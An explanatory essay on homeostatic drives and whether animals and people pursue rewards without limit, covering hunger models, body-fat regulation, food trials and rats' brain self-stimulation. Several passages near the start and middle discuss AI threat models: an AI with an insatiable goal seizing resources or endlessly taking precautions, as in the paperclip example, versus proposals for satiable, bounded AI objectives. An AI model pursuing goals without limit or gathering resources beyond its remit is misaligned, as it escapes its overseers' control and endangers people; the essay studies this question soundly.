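# Homeostatic drives and unbounded pursuit in animals and people

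## Setpoints, satiation and what would count as unbounded pursuit

Homeostasis keeps an internal variable, such as temperature or body fat, near a value at which an organism functions well. Much animal motivation serves it. A thirsty animal looks for water, drinks, and then loses interest in water, and a cold one moves into the sun until it warms up. People have the same drives, yet some eat so much that they become ill, take a drug until they have lost everything else, or keep earning long after they have more than they could spend. This raises the question of whether a creature whose drives switch off can still pursue something without limit, and if so, how.

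Consciousness researchers often picture an agent as balancing several needs. The list of signs of consciousness by Butlin, Long and colleagues, reproduced in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), includes agency, especially where it involves "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) adds homeostatic regulation as a speculative sign, based on theories that tie consciousness to staying alive. Arguments about dangerous AI often start instead from a machine with one goal and no point at which it has enough. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. The question is whether an agent of the first kind can behave like the second. Pihlakas and Pyykkö come close to saying that a machine cannot. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports their view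 that bounded homeostatic objectives are a safer target because they weaken the incentive to extreme action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, reject the idea that having several needs rules out unbounded pursuit. They do so in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

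### Hunger as a regulated need

Homeostasis works by negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that reduces it. In hunger, the regulated variable is roughly the body's store of energy. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) summarises how the hormones leptin, insulin and ghrelin signal fat, carbohydrate and hunger, respectively, to a region of the hypothalamus. The same hormones act on the dopamine neurons involved in learning from reward. Leptin and insulin dampen those neurons and reduce feeding, while ghrelin excites them and increases feeding.

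A setpoint is the value to which a regulated variable returns after a disturbance. It may be the value at which several opposing processes balance, so the brain need not store it as a number. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable. Drive is the motivation that arises from the distance between the variable's present value and its setpoint. Satiation is the fall in the value of a reward as the animal gets more of it. A hungry animal, for example, values its first mouthful of food far more than its fiftieth.

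Somewhat different signals make an animal work for food or water and make it stop. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment by McFarland (1969) on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland disconnected the green key and gave them a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals quickly started pecking it, then slowed down as they filled. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and the animals never started pecking it. When McFarland split the water between the two routes, the point at which the animals stopped depended only on the total. Since the animals learned from water in the mouth but stopped because of water in the gut, something that tastes right but delivers nothing can keep an appetite going.

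Setpoints can also move. In allostasis, the defended value itself changes with experience or expected demand. This is easy to confuse with anticipation that leaves the setpoint unchanged. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) injected rats daily with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each day. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. On the allostatic interpretation, the rats' setpoint had risen in anticipation of the cooling. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce the same temperature pattern with a fixed setpoint and a learned response that counteracts the expected cooling. The difference matters for arguments about limits because a setpoint that experience can move is a weaker limit.

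Two everyday words also need a fixed sense. Wanting is being moved to pursue something. Liking is enjoying it once one has it.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin turned all this into a mathematical model, which makes it possible to say exactly what a purely homeostatic creature could and could not do. They describe the body's state $H$ as a list of regulated variables $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, each with its setpoint $h_i^*$. Drive is the distance of the whole state from the setpoints:

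$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ fix how steeply drive grows with distance. An outcome that changes the body's state by $K$ (a meal, say) then has a reward equal to the drive it removes:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

A learning system stores these rewards and repeats the actions that earned them. The creature has many needs but a single number to reduce, so an agent with many needs is less different from an agent that pursues one quantity than it looks. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) makes much the same point about its own agent, which keeps its needs distinct and makes sure that each gets met, but must still choose among actions by one criterion.

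For a single variable with $n = 2m$, drive is the square of the deficit. An animal is 10 units short of food, and a pellet supplies 4.

| Pellet | Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −6 | 4 | 36 | −32 |

The third pellet takes the animal as far past the setpoint as it had been short of it, so it brings no reward. The fourth is punishing. The definition of reward is enough to make the animal stop eating, without a separate stopping rule.

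Under the same definition, each reward is one drive level minus the next, so the intermediate levels cancel when the rewards are added up. The total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, even for an animal that eats every day for ten years. Suppose the animal eats two pellets and collects a reward of 96. Over the next day it burns 8 units, which raises its deficit from 2 back to 10 and its drive from 4 to 100, for a reward of −96. Its total is then zero, as it is for any sequence of events that returns the animal to its starting state.

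The clause about burning energy is essential. If we counted the meals but not the hunger between them, the animal would gain 96 a day indefinitely, and it would gain more by getting hungry faster.

The cancelling is exact only if a reward tomorrow counts as much as a reward today. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals had better not count that way. A creature that weighs all times equally cares only about where it starts and finishes, so a route through near-starvation is as good as a direct one. Once later rewards count for less, relief is worth having early, and Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour which collects the most discounted reward is also the behaviour which keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. Discounting does let a hungry animal turn a small profit on a loop, because the meal comes first and the renewed hunger later. If each day's delay takes off a tenth,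 and hunger returns just before the next meal, the daily loop is worth 96 − 86.4 = 9.6. But the profits shrink too, and an endless run of such days adds up to 96. Metoyer proves the general version: with or without discounting, no course of action earns more than the drive the creature started with. (The cap limits the reward and not the behaviour: Metoyer's trained agents, once they had an action that reset their needs, mostly failed their task.)

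Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents stay within a limited distance of their setpoint even while they are still learning what is good for them. One agent started 30 units from its setpoint, with no prior learning, and moved one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials, it was never more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents run for 1,500 trials each, the greatest distance any agent reached was 61 units.

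### How pursuit could get past the setpoint

Runaway reward, then, needs some departure from the model. Keramati and Gutkin supply several themselves.

For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant $T$ to the reward of each portion, regardless of the body's state. If each pellet in the example gets a bonus of 40, the rewards become 104, 72, 40, 8 and −24. The animal now eats four pellets instead of two, leaving it with a surplus of 6. This is an escape from a setpoint, meaning pursuit that continues after the need behind it has been met, or that follows a setpoint that has moved. The pursuit is still bounded. They show that, for squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$, which here is 5 units, and the animal settles as near to the new setpoint as its pellets allow.

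But $K$, the nourishment, is in the denominator, so the less a portion feeds the animal, the further the effective setpoint moves. If a reward provides $T$ but no nourishment, there is no stopping point, and the thousandth unit is worth 40, the same as the first. Unlike food, which always has some bulk, an electric current delivered straight to the brain has none.

A mistaken estimate can have a similar effect. An animal has to judge a mouthful before digesting it, so in Keramati and Gutkin's model it estimates $K$ from taste. They suggest that animals find saccharin attractive because its taste leads them to expect energy that saccharin doesn't supply. An animal 10 units short that mistakes each sip for a 4-unit pellet expects a reward of 64 every time, because sipping never reduces its deficit. In this case, though, experience can correct the estimate, and an ordinary meal removes the deficit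 that made the sip attractive.

Alternatively, the setpoint may rise. If every pellet raised it by 4, the animal would always be 10 units short and the next pellet would always be worth 64. By the model's full accounting, the animal would gain nothing, because each rise in the setpoint would cancel the pellet's benefit, but it would keep eating. Keramati and Gutkin kept the setpoint fixed, but they suggested that a setpoint that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance and, through it, addiction and obesity. A version of the model for cocaine followed.

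The widest gap, which they acknowledge, is that the theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. They name social rewards and novelty as cases it does not yet cover. Nobody has shown that esteem has a setpoint the way blood sugar does. The model also tracks the state of the body but not stored food, which can still be valuable to an animal with a full stomach if it can foresee next winter.

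### The case for and against the inference

The inference from the model that a creature rests when all its needs are met requires three assumptions: every drive switches off at some attainable value, that value stays fixed, and nothing apart from the drives moves the creature to act.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby held that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) builds on this to argue that no physical system could compute a complete utility function, which would give every possible outcome a single score. Heylighen concludes that the standard story of an AI driven to seize resources to serve one final goal does not apply to real intelligence. This supports the premise that living things do not maximise one simple quantity, but only weakly supports the conclusion, because an animal that regulates many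 variables can still want more territory. Heylighen also credits evolved organisms with a drive to maintain *and expand* themselves, and finds language models safe partly because they lack organisms' interest in dominance and competition for resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not every desire is satiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land keeps an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters, so the desire for oxygen is satiable. The desires for wealth, acclaim and improving the world are less satiable. Adding a satiable preference to an insatiable one leaves the combination insatiable, so a creature with ninety-nine drives that switch off and one that does not will put its effort into the last once the others are satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* takes a more favourable view of satiation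 but runs into the same difficulty. It uses hunger as its model of a harmless drive. Most people would lie or steal to eat if they had to, so stable societies arrange things so that they don't have to. But people who are not struggling for food also have more time to organise a rebellion. Likewise, if most of an agent's motives are easy to satisfy but a few are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to direct its behaviour.

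Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that satiable goals are not enough to limit pursuit. An agent that wants only to have one car painted red could keep working to make surer that the car is red and to defend it against anybody who might repaint it. A cap on reward prevents this only if further effort has a downside for the agent. Suppose the first precaution adds 1/2 to the agent's reward, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The total never exceeds 1, but another precaution is always worth taking if it has no downside. If the effort of each precaution subtracts 1/100, the agent stops after six.

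Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a powerful machine would stay lazy in this way. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say that planning is simpler and more stable when it keeps pushing in one direction than when it pushes a little and then stops. Their point is weaker for animals, which tire and have other things to do, than for people, who can hire help and earn interest while they sleep. Engineers who want to give machines internal needs also don't rely on those needs to limit themselves. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) recommends explicit bounds on such drives to prevent runaway optimisation.

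Whether the inference holds for animals and people is therefore mostly an empirical question. It depends on which drives they have and what happens to those drives when an animal or person gets what it was pursuing.

### Four tests

Pursuit can sensibly be called unbounded if nothing in the motivation itself would end it, since sleep or death eventually stops any animal. Pursuit is unbounded in this sense if it passes at least one of four tests.

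1. The reward does not satiate. The next unit is worth about as much as the last, however many the creature has already had. Good evidence comes from long sessions with free access, because a short one may end before satiation sets in. An animal that collapses at the lever has not satiated, and neither has one that stops because the experimenter went home.

2. The target rises as the creature reaches it. A single shift is not enough: the palatable pellets above moved the limit by 5 units and there it stayed. Each success has to bring a further rise, so that the creature is never closer to having enough.

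3. The end is limited but the means sought are not. Somebody may want nothing more than a safe old age and find that no sum of money feels safe. The red car belongs here, and oxygen is the counterexample, at least where air is plentiful.

4. No upper limit exists on what is wanted. Wanting to have more than one's rivals is like this if the rivals can keep adding to what they have, and so is wanting the world to be better. This can be true even where satiation is plain. If the hundredth unit is worth a hundredth of the first, the reward has lost nearly all of its value, but there is still no amount at which the creature would turn down one more.

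A pursuit can pass one test and fail the rest, and the right remedy depends partly on which one it passes. Making a drug less potent does not stop a target from rising with every dose. Insurance might help a person who hoards out of fear, but it would do little for one who wants to be the richest in town.

Displacement, the crowding out of other needs by one pursuit, is a separate matter from whether that pursuit is unbounded, though it is usually what makes a case famous, as with the rat that starves beside its food. Ordinary drives also displace one another. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a large deficit in one variable lowers the reward for relieving another, and they cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the first pellet in the example is worth 64 to an animal that is only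 hungry, and about 35 to one that is equally short of water. The thirsty animal neglects its food only until it drinks. A pursuit can also be unbounded without displacing other needs, as when a person adds to a fortune during office hours for forty years and never reaches an amount that is enough, but never misses a meal.

Displacement also depends heavily on circumstances. An animal with one lever and one hour a day to eat has to give something up if it presses at all, but the same animal, with the same appetite for the lever, may give up nothing in a larger cage where food is always available.

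## Overeating and the regulation of body fat

The feedback that regulates hunger is unusually well documented, and in one sense it works very well. People often gain about 10 kg over midlife, and in *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, Lund, Lund and colleagues (2020) estimate that this reflects an error of about 0.2% of the energy eaten in that time. Yet about 11% of men and 15% of women worldwide had obesity in 2014, according to figures cited in *The evolution of body fatness* (Speakman, 2018). The two findings are compatible because a small error adds up if it keeps going in the same direction. But a drive that switches off reliably should correct such an error, and in many people hunger doesn't.

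### From fat to appetite

In the 1950s, Kennedy noticed that rats match their eating closely to their needs, even in the cold or while nursing, and that damage to the hypothalamus disrupts this. Kennedy suggested that fat tissue releases a signal that acts on the hypothalamus. Hervey then surgically joined pairs of rats so that they shared a blood supply, and damaged the hypothalamus of one rat in each pair. That rat overate and became obese. Its partner, whose hypothalamus was intact, ate less and became thin.

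Researchers identified one such signal, leptin, in 1994. Fat tissue releases leptin roughly in proportion to its mass. The hormone travels to the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, where it excites neurons that suppress eating and inhibits neurons that promote it. According to *Physiology of energy homeostasis* (Chapelot and Charlot, 2019), leptin also makes the body use more of its stored fat. When fat stores shrink, leptin falls, appetite rises and the body burns less energy.

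People who cannot make leptin are always ravenous and become severely obese, and injections of leptin cure them. Most people with obesity already have a great deal of leptin, and Speakman reports that giving them more had very little effect, although it had once looked like a general treatment for obesity. Their brains may have become resistant to leptin, or leptin may mainly signal a shortage, so its absence causes hunger but an excess does little to stop people eating.

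The signals that start and stop meals come mostly from the gut, not from a growing fat store. Speakman's laboratory scanned six mice every two hours for a day and found that their body fat hardly changed. It fell during the first four hours of night-time feeding, so rising fat could not have ended the meals they ate then. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which promotes eating. As food arrives, the gut releases cholecystokinin, GLP-1 and peptide YY, which suppress it. Cholecystokinin appears in the blood within ten minutes of the first mouthful and peaks after about an hour. Leptin, the slower signal from fat, strengthens the effect of cholecystokinin and GLP-1 in the brainstem, so body fat can still influence the size of a meal.

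### Three accounts of what holds weight in place

This evidence doesn't establish that the brain defends a particular amount of fat. The oldest account is that it does, with a single setpoint, while the second is that weight simply settles where intake and expenditure balance. Speakman's example is a person who starts eating an extra apple a day, worth 240 kJ. A heavier body burns more energy, so the person gains weight only until the body burns an extra 240 kJ a day. If each additional kilogram takes 100 kJ a day to maintain, the gain stops at 2.4 kg. If the person gives up the apple, the 2.4 kg slowly disappear, as if the body had been defending its old weight. Intake and expenditure end up nearly equal under either account, so the 0.2% error is poor evidence for a setpoint.

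Speakman prefers a third account, with two intervention points and a zone of indifference between them. Inside the zone, food, habit and circumstances determine weight. The body corrects strongly only when fat falls below the lower point or rises above the upper one.

| Account | After forced overfeeding | During and after a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Single setpoint | Appetite falls and expenditure rises until the extra fat is gone | Hunger rises and expenditure falls until the lost fat is back |
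| Settling point | Appetite stays normal, and weight drifts down because a heavier body burns more | No special hunger, and weight stays down for as long as the diet lasts |
| Two intervention points | Little response inside the zone, strong resistance above it | Little response inside the zone, strong hunger below it |

All three accounts allow weight to fall after overfeeding, so appetite is better evidence for distinguishing between them. Lund and colleagues describe two rhesus monkeys that ate nothing for up to 35 days after prolonged overfeeding. Rats and mice also eat less until their weight returns to normal. The settling-point account does not predict either response.

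The evidence from people is harder to interpret. In one experiment, pairs of identical twins ate a total of 84,000 kcal more than they needed and gained about 8 kg. Four months after going home, they had lost 7 of the 8 kg. But they had also gone back to their usual meals, and Chapelot and Charlot point out that nobody knows how much of such a recovery is physiological. Three days of overfeeding did not reduce what people ate afterwards, while 21 days reduced it markedly, roughly as expected if only the longer period pushed them past an upper point. That point also seems to differ a great deal between people. When researchers overfed inmates of a Vermont prison for ten weeks, only a few gained weight easily, and some naturally thin people say they would like to be heavier but can't gain the weight.

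The signal behind the upper limit on body fat is unknown. After rodents are overfed, their leptin returns to normal within a couple of days, while they are still eating very little. Lund and colleagues therefore argue that some other hormone must be involved, but they have no candidate that fits.

The response to dieting is stronger and better understood. After losing 10% of their weight, both lean and obese people burned 10 to 15% less energy at rest, a larger drop than the lost tissue explains. Their muscles also worked more efficiently, and they were more motivated to eat. Leptin treatment reversed these changes, so during weight loss leptin does behave as a regulatory signal should. About half of dieters relapse within a year. Speakman also cites a review of 32 controlled feeding studies in people, which found that a setpoint fitted the results better than a settling point. A settling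 point fitted better in mice on a high-fat diet, which got fat even though a setpoint model predicted that they would burn off the excess and stay lean.

Two intervention points are consistent with both results and with Speakman's view of how obesity evolved. In his view, the lower point stays up because fat helps an animal survive illnesses during which it can't eat, and predation keeps the upper point down because fatter animals are easier to catch. Once our ancestors had fire, weapons and larger groups, predators mattered less, and random mutation let the upper point drift upwards in some lineages. Higginson and colleagues objected that a change in predation should move both points together. Speakman replied that the distribution of body weights in the United States has stretched mainly at the heavy end, as expected if only the upper point drifted.

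The dieting results raise a difficulty for this account. An obese person who has lost 10% of their weight is usually still obese and nowhere near starvation, but their body reacts as though they had fallen below the lower point. Either some people have very high lower points, or the lower point rises as weight rises. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* cites evidence that long overnutrition can raise the setpoint. This would be allostasis, and it would make the limit much weaker than it looks at any one time.

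Feedback could also regulate body fat without a fixed target. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* models this with two lines on a graph of food intake against body fat. The first slopes up and shows how much fat a given intake will sustain. The second shows how much an animal chooses to eat at a given level of fat, and it slopes down because leptin suppresses appetite. Body fat settles where the lines cross. Exercise shifts the first line, so exercising animals get thinner while eating more. A change in appetite shifts the second, so eating and fat rise or fall together. The model fits a large set of rodent experiments and explains how a working feedback loop can hold weight steady at a level that depends on diet. However, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, found no consensus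 on any of the accounts of weight regulation, and no consistent evidence of biological control in large population studies.

### Food that raises the level

Keramati and Gutkin's model gives palatable food a bonus, and so predicts overeating that levels off above the setpoint. Their simulated agent also preferred palatable food to ordinary food of the same nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the bonus to opioid signals in the brain's reward system, which satiety signals fail to block.

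The best-known test of how modern food affects intake supports the claim that it causes overeating, but does not clearly support the bonus. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks. The participants got ultra-processed meals, made largely from industrial ingredients and additives, for two weeks and unprocessed meals for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, offered about twice as much food as anybody needed, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

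But the participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute, and the solid food in those meals contained about 85% more energy per gram. Speed could matter because satiety signals arrive late. If the delay is ten minutes, eating 17 kcal a minute faster adds 170 kcal to each meal, or 510 kcal over three meals. The ten minutes is an assumption and the close match with the observed 508 kcal is luck, but the calculation shows that a modest delay is enough to produce the extra intake without any extra pleasure. A later trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, supports the role of speed. It compared a fast and a slow diet, both about 95% ultra-processed, for two weeks each, and found that the effect of speed on intake lasted.

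It is less clear whether the overeating itself lasts. In Hall's trial, intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal a day, though in the second week people were still eating 459 kcal a day more than on the other diet. The trial ended too soon to show whether the gap would have kept closing, but at the same rate it would have disappeared within about another month.

Later trials have mostly found smaller effects as they got longer and confined participants less. The exception is a Japanese trial, described in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, in which nine men ate 813.5 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food and gained 1.1 kg more, but each diet lasted only a week. A 2025 trial in men found no difference in energy intake. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered food to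 55 overweight or obese adults in England for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official healthy-eating advice, and people lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. They had been getting two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food before they joined, so even the ultra-processed diet was probably an improvement on their usual one.

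Reviewers disagree about what these trials show. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* concludes that they converge on higher intake and less favourable weight outcomes. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, argue that the ward effects are probably transient and note that people have not gained weight on the more processed diet in any trial outside a ward. The first review seems right about the direction of the effect, and the second gives a fair warning against extrapolating two weeks of overeating to a lifetime. A gain of 0.9 kg a fortnight would come to more than 23 kg a year, far more than most people who eat this way gain.

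### Eating on cue

Learned cues, as well as food itself, can make a sated animal start eating. In *Amygdalo-Hypothalamic Circuit Allows Learned Cues to Override Satiety and Promote Eating*, Petrovich, Setlow and colleagues (2002) trained hungry rats with two sounds, one of which always came before food pellets. The rats then had unlimited food for more than a week. On the test days, they had free access to pellets for an hour in their home cages and another ten minutes in the test chamber before the researchers played one of the sounds. The rats ate more during the sound that had been paired with food than during the other one. The pellets were the same in both tests, so taste cannot explain the difference.

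The researchers suspected that a pathway was involved that runs from the basolateral amygdala, which helps attach value to cues, to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps start feeding. These regions connect mostly within the same side of the brain. In one group of rats, the researchers therefore destroyed the amygdala region on one side and the hypothalamic region on the other, leaving neither side with a working connection. These rats ate the same amount whichever sound was playing. Rats with equally large injuries confined to one side kept a working connection on the other, and they responded to the food sound as uninjured rats did.

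The disconnected rats had learned what the sound meant, and they ate normally without it. They gained about 72 g during their week of free feeding, compared with 71 g for the others. So the circuit allows a learned cue to trigger eating despite satiety, but ordinary hunger doesn't depend on it. The experiment doesn't show that such cues make rats fat, because each test lasted only ten minutes and a rat could easily compensate by eating less at the next meal. A person who passes the same bakery every day encounters such cues much more often, and may or may not eat less later to compensate.

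### Strengthening the signal to stop

GLP-1 drugs test the effect of prolonging a signal to stop eating. The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after a meal, and it breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1 but stays in the body for days, so the signal is present before a meal begins. Users feel full sooner and eat less. In SURMOUNT-5, a trial that Aronne and colleagues published in 2025, adults with obesity lost an average of 13.7% of their weight over 72 weeks on semaglutide and 20.2% on tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone. Researchers are also studying GLP-1 drugs as treatments for heavy drinking and drug use.

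So the appetite of people with obesity still responds to a satiety signal, if the signal is strong enough and lasts. This is hard to explain if overeating is simply unregulated. But the drugs don't seem to establish a new setpoint. In a 2026 review in the *BMJ*, West and colleagues pooled studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs and found that they regained about 0.4 kg a month, a rate that would return them to their starting weight in less than two years. In terms of the two lines, the drug lowers the appetite line for as long as a person takes it, and body fat moves to the new crossing. When treatment stops, the line goes back up and body fat rises again. A defended setpoint would also produce regain, so we can't tell from regain alone which account is right.

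### The four tests

Overeating has a limit, so it is not an example of pursuing a reward that never satiates. People in Hall's ward ended their meals even when offered twice the food they needed, and overfed animals may refuse food for weeks. Leptin deficiency comes closest to an exception, since people who have it are hungry all the time, but they lack the leptin signal, and replacing it restores the limit.

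This pursuit would most plausibly become unbounded through a rising target. There is evidence that overnutrition raises the setpoint, and Lund and colleagues report that people gain about half a kilogram over the holidays and often haven't lost it all by the next ones. For the pursuit to be unbounded, however, each gain would have to cause another indefinitely. The target doesn't seem to keep rising like this, since weight usually levels off. Speakman's model predicts that whole populations will level off too, and by 2018 obesity had begun to stabilise in several countries, especially among children.

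Eating is also not an unlimited means to a limited end, because animals can store fat only up to about 40% of their body weight. Food kept outside the body needs separate treatment, since a chipmunk's winter cache can hold as much energy as fat weighing more than ten times the animal's body weight. Researchers do, however, also use hoarding to gauge how much fat a rat defends. Overeating most clearly fails the last test, for wants with no upper limit, because hardly anybody wants to be as fat as possible and many people who overeat are trying to weigh less.

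Overeating also displaces little other activity. Hall's participants were equally physically active on both diets, and they overate at ordinary mealtimes without giving anything up to do it. Overeating does push body fat above its setpoint, sometimes far enough to shorten a person's life, but in most people it reaches another, higher limit.

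## Rats that stimulate their own brains

Many animals will repeat an action that delivers electric current or light to certain parts of their brains. This effect is called brain stimulation reward. Researchers have found it in goldfish, monkeys and people, though most of the evidence comes from rats. The stimulation neither fills the stomach nor adds to body fat, and it is the clearest case of an animal with ordinary drives wanting something that doesn't satiate. The effect is also the source of the popular story that a rat will press a lever until it starves, which is true of some rats under some conditions.

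### The discovery

James Olds was a psychologist of learning who had barely operated on a brain when he came to McGill University in 1953. He aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and missed. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, an X-ray showed the tip well forward of its target, but the rat died before anyone could recover its brain and find the exact spot. Earlier, Olds had let the rat wander around an enclosure and switched on a brief current whenever it entered a particular corner. The rat kept going back there. He could then steer it to almost any other place within minutes by rewarding each step in the right direction.

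Peter Milner, a graduate student who was teaching Olds the surgery, built a box in which a rat could deliver the current to itself by pressing a lever. In *James Olds*, Thompson (1999) quotes Olds's description of the first rat they put in it. After two to five minutes of learning, the rat pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned the current off half an hour later, it pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep. A single shock given without a lever press was enough to make it start pressing again.

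Olds and Milner published their findings in 1954, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described the method in its developed form. Each press delivered a weak alternating current for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Rats that got no current pressed about 25 times in their first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and those with the best placements reached one or two presses a second within minutes. Rates were as high as 7,000 presses an hour with electrodes in part of the midbrain and often about 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, but only about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

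Olds's rats worked hard for a stimulus that corrected no deficit. This was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of the time, that reward is nothing more than the reduction of a drive. Keramati and Gutkin's model is a modern version of the same idea. Rewarding sites were also common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 were rewarding and 11 punishing.

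Critics suggested that the current merely excited the rats, so they pressed whatever was in front of them, or that each shock left something like an itch that the next one relieved. Olds tested hungry rats in a maze with the current as the only reward. They learned it almost as fast as rats running for food, and by the end they ran just as fast. An itch was unlikely to last overnight, yet the rats also improved on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day. Their average time on that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three.

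To measure how strongly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid for three more at the other. He increased the shock to the rat's feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats tolerated far stronger shocks for stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food. Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. In a later popular article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he wrote that rats would tolerate four times as much shock for stimulation as for food.

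### Twenty-six hours at the lever

Olds tested whether the reward satiates by leaving rats with the lever for up to 48 hours. Rats given an hour a day had pressed at the same rate throughout each session for months, but an hour may be too short for satiation to appear. In the longer test, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then went back to pressing at the same rate. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes typically continued for as long as they were physically able.

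Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex and the septal area, behaved differently. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever about 1,000 times in a day, whether it had the lever for one hour or for all 24. Olds called this genuine satiation. A one-hour test would barely have shown a difference between the two kinds of site.

In the longest run, Valenstein and Beer (1964) followed one rat for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, day and night, or about 841,000 in all. If it pressed at 5,000 an hour while it was at the lever, it spent only about a third of the day there. No rat survives 20 days without water, so this one must have left the lever to drink, and it almost certainly ate and slept too, even though the stimulation never stopped being rewarding.

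### Which rats starve

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) got a very different result when they gave rats one hour a day to get both food and stimulation. Of ten rats with hypothalamic electrodes, six spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved themselves. The other four kept their weight, as did all four rats with septal electrodes.

The short session matters, since Valenstein and Beer's rat could stop pressing at any time and find the lever still working when it came back. So does the electrode's position. *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) describes a test in which Spies (1965) had hungry rats choose between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation even after long food deprivation, while rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

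Rossi and Stutz found an even sharper difference between rats in their own experiment, which used half-hour sessions in which the rats had to get all their food or water for the day. The rats that gave up food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, or in the ventral tegmental area, where its fibres converge.

| Experiment | Electrode site | Gave up food | Kept eating |
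|---|---|---|---|
| Routtenberg and Lindy | Hypothalamus | 6 | 4 |
| Routtenberg and Lindy | Septal area | 0 | 4 |
| Rossi and Stutz | Medial forebrain bundle or ventral tegmental area | 8 | 0 |
| Rossi and Stutz | Other sites | 0 | 8 |

Fewer than half of these 30 rats starved themselves, but the popular version leaves out the others. Olds's own article describes rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat, "renounced food almost altogether" and would have died if the experimenter hadn't stepped in. It doesn't mention any that kept eating. In a French teaching text on the ENS Lyon website, a rat stimulates itself without a break and no longer takes the time to eat. That rat's electrode is in the septal area, where Olds found satiation and where none of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved.

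In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose steadily. The paper presents this as an unambiguous refutation of the idea that the rewarding effect of stimulation overrides the need to eat. But these rats received the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between it and food. The study is good evidence that the current itself doesn't suppress a rat's appetite for long, but it provides little evidence about what happens when rats have to work for the current.

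### Does the current feel like a meal?

Spies suggested that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus might activate the signals that a meal normally produces, so the rat would neglect its food because it felt fed. Routtenberg and Lindy similarly suggested that the current might reduce eating by changing body temperature and blood glucose. If either explanation is right, the rat starves because the stimulation distorts its hunger signals, and its starvation doesn't show whether it could want something without limit.

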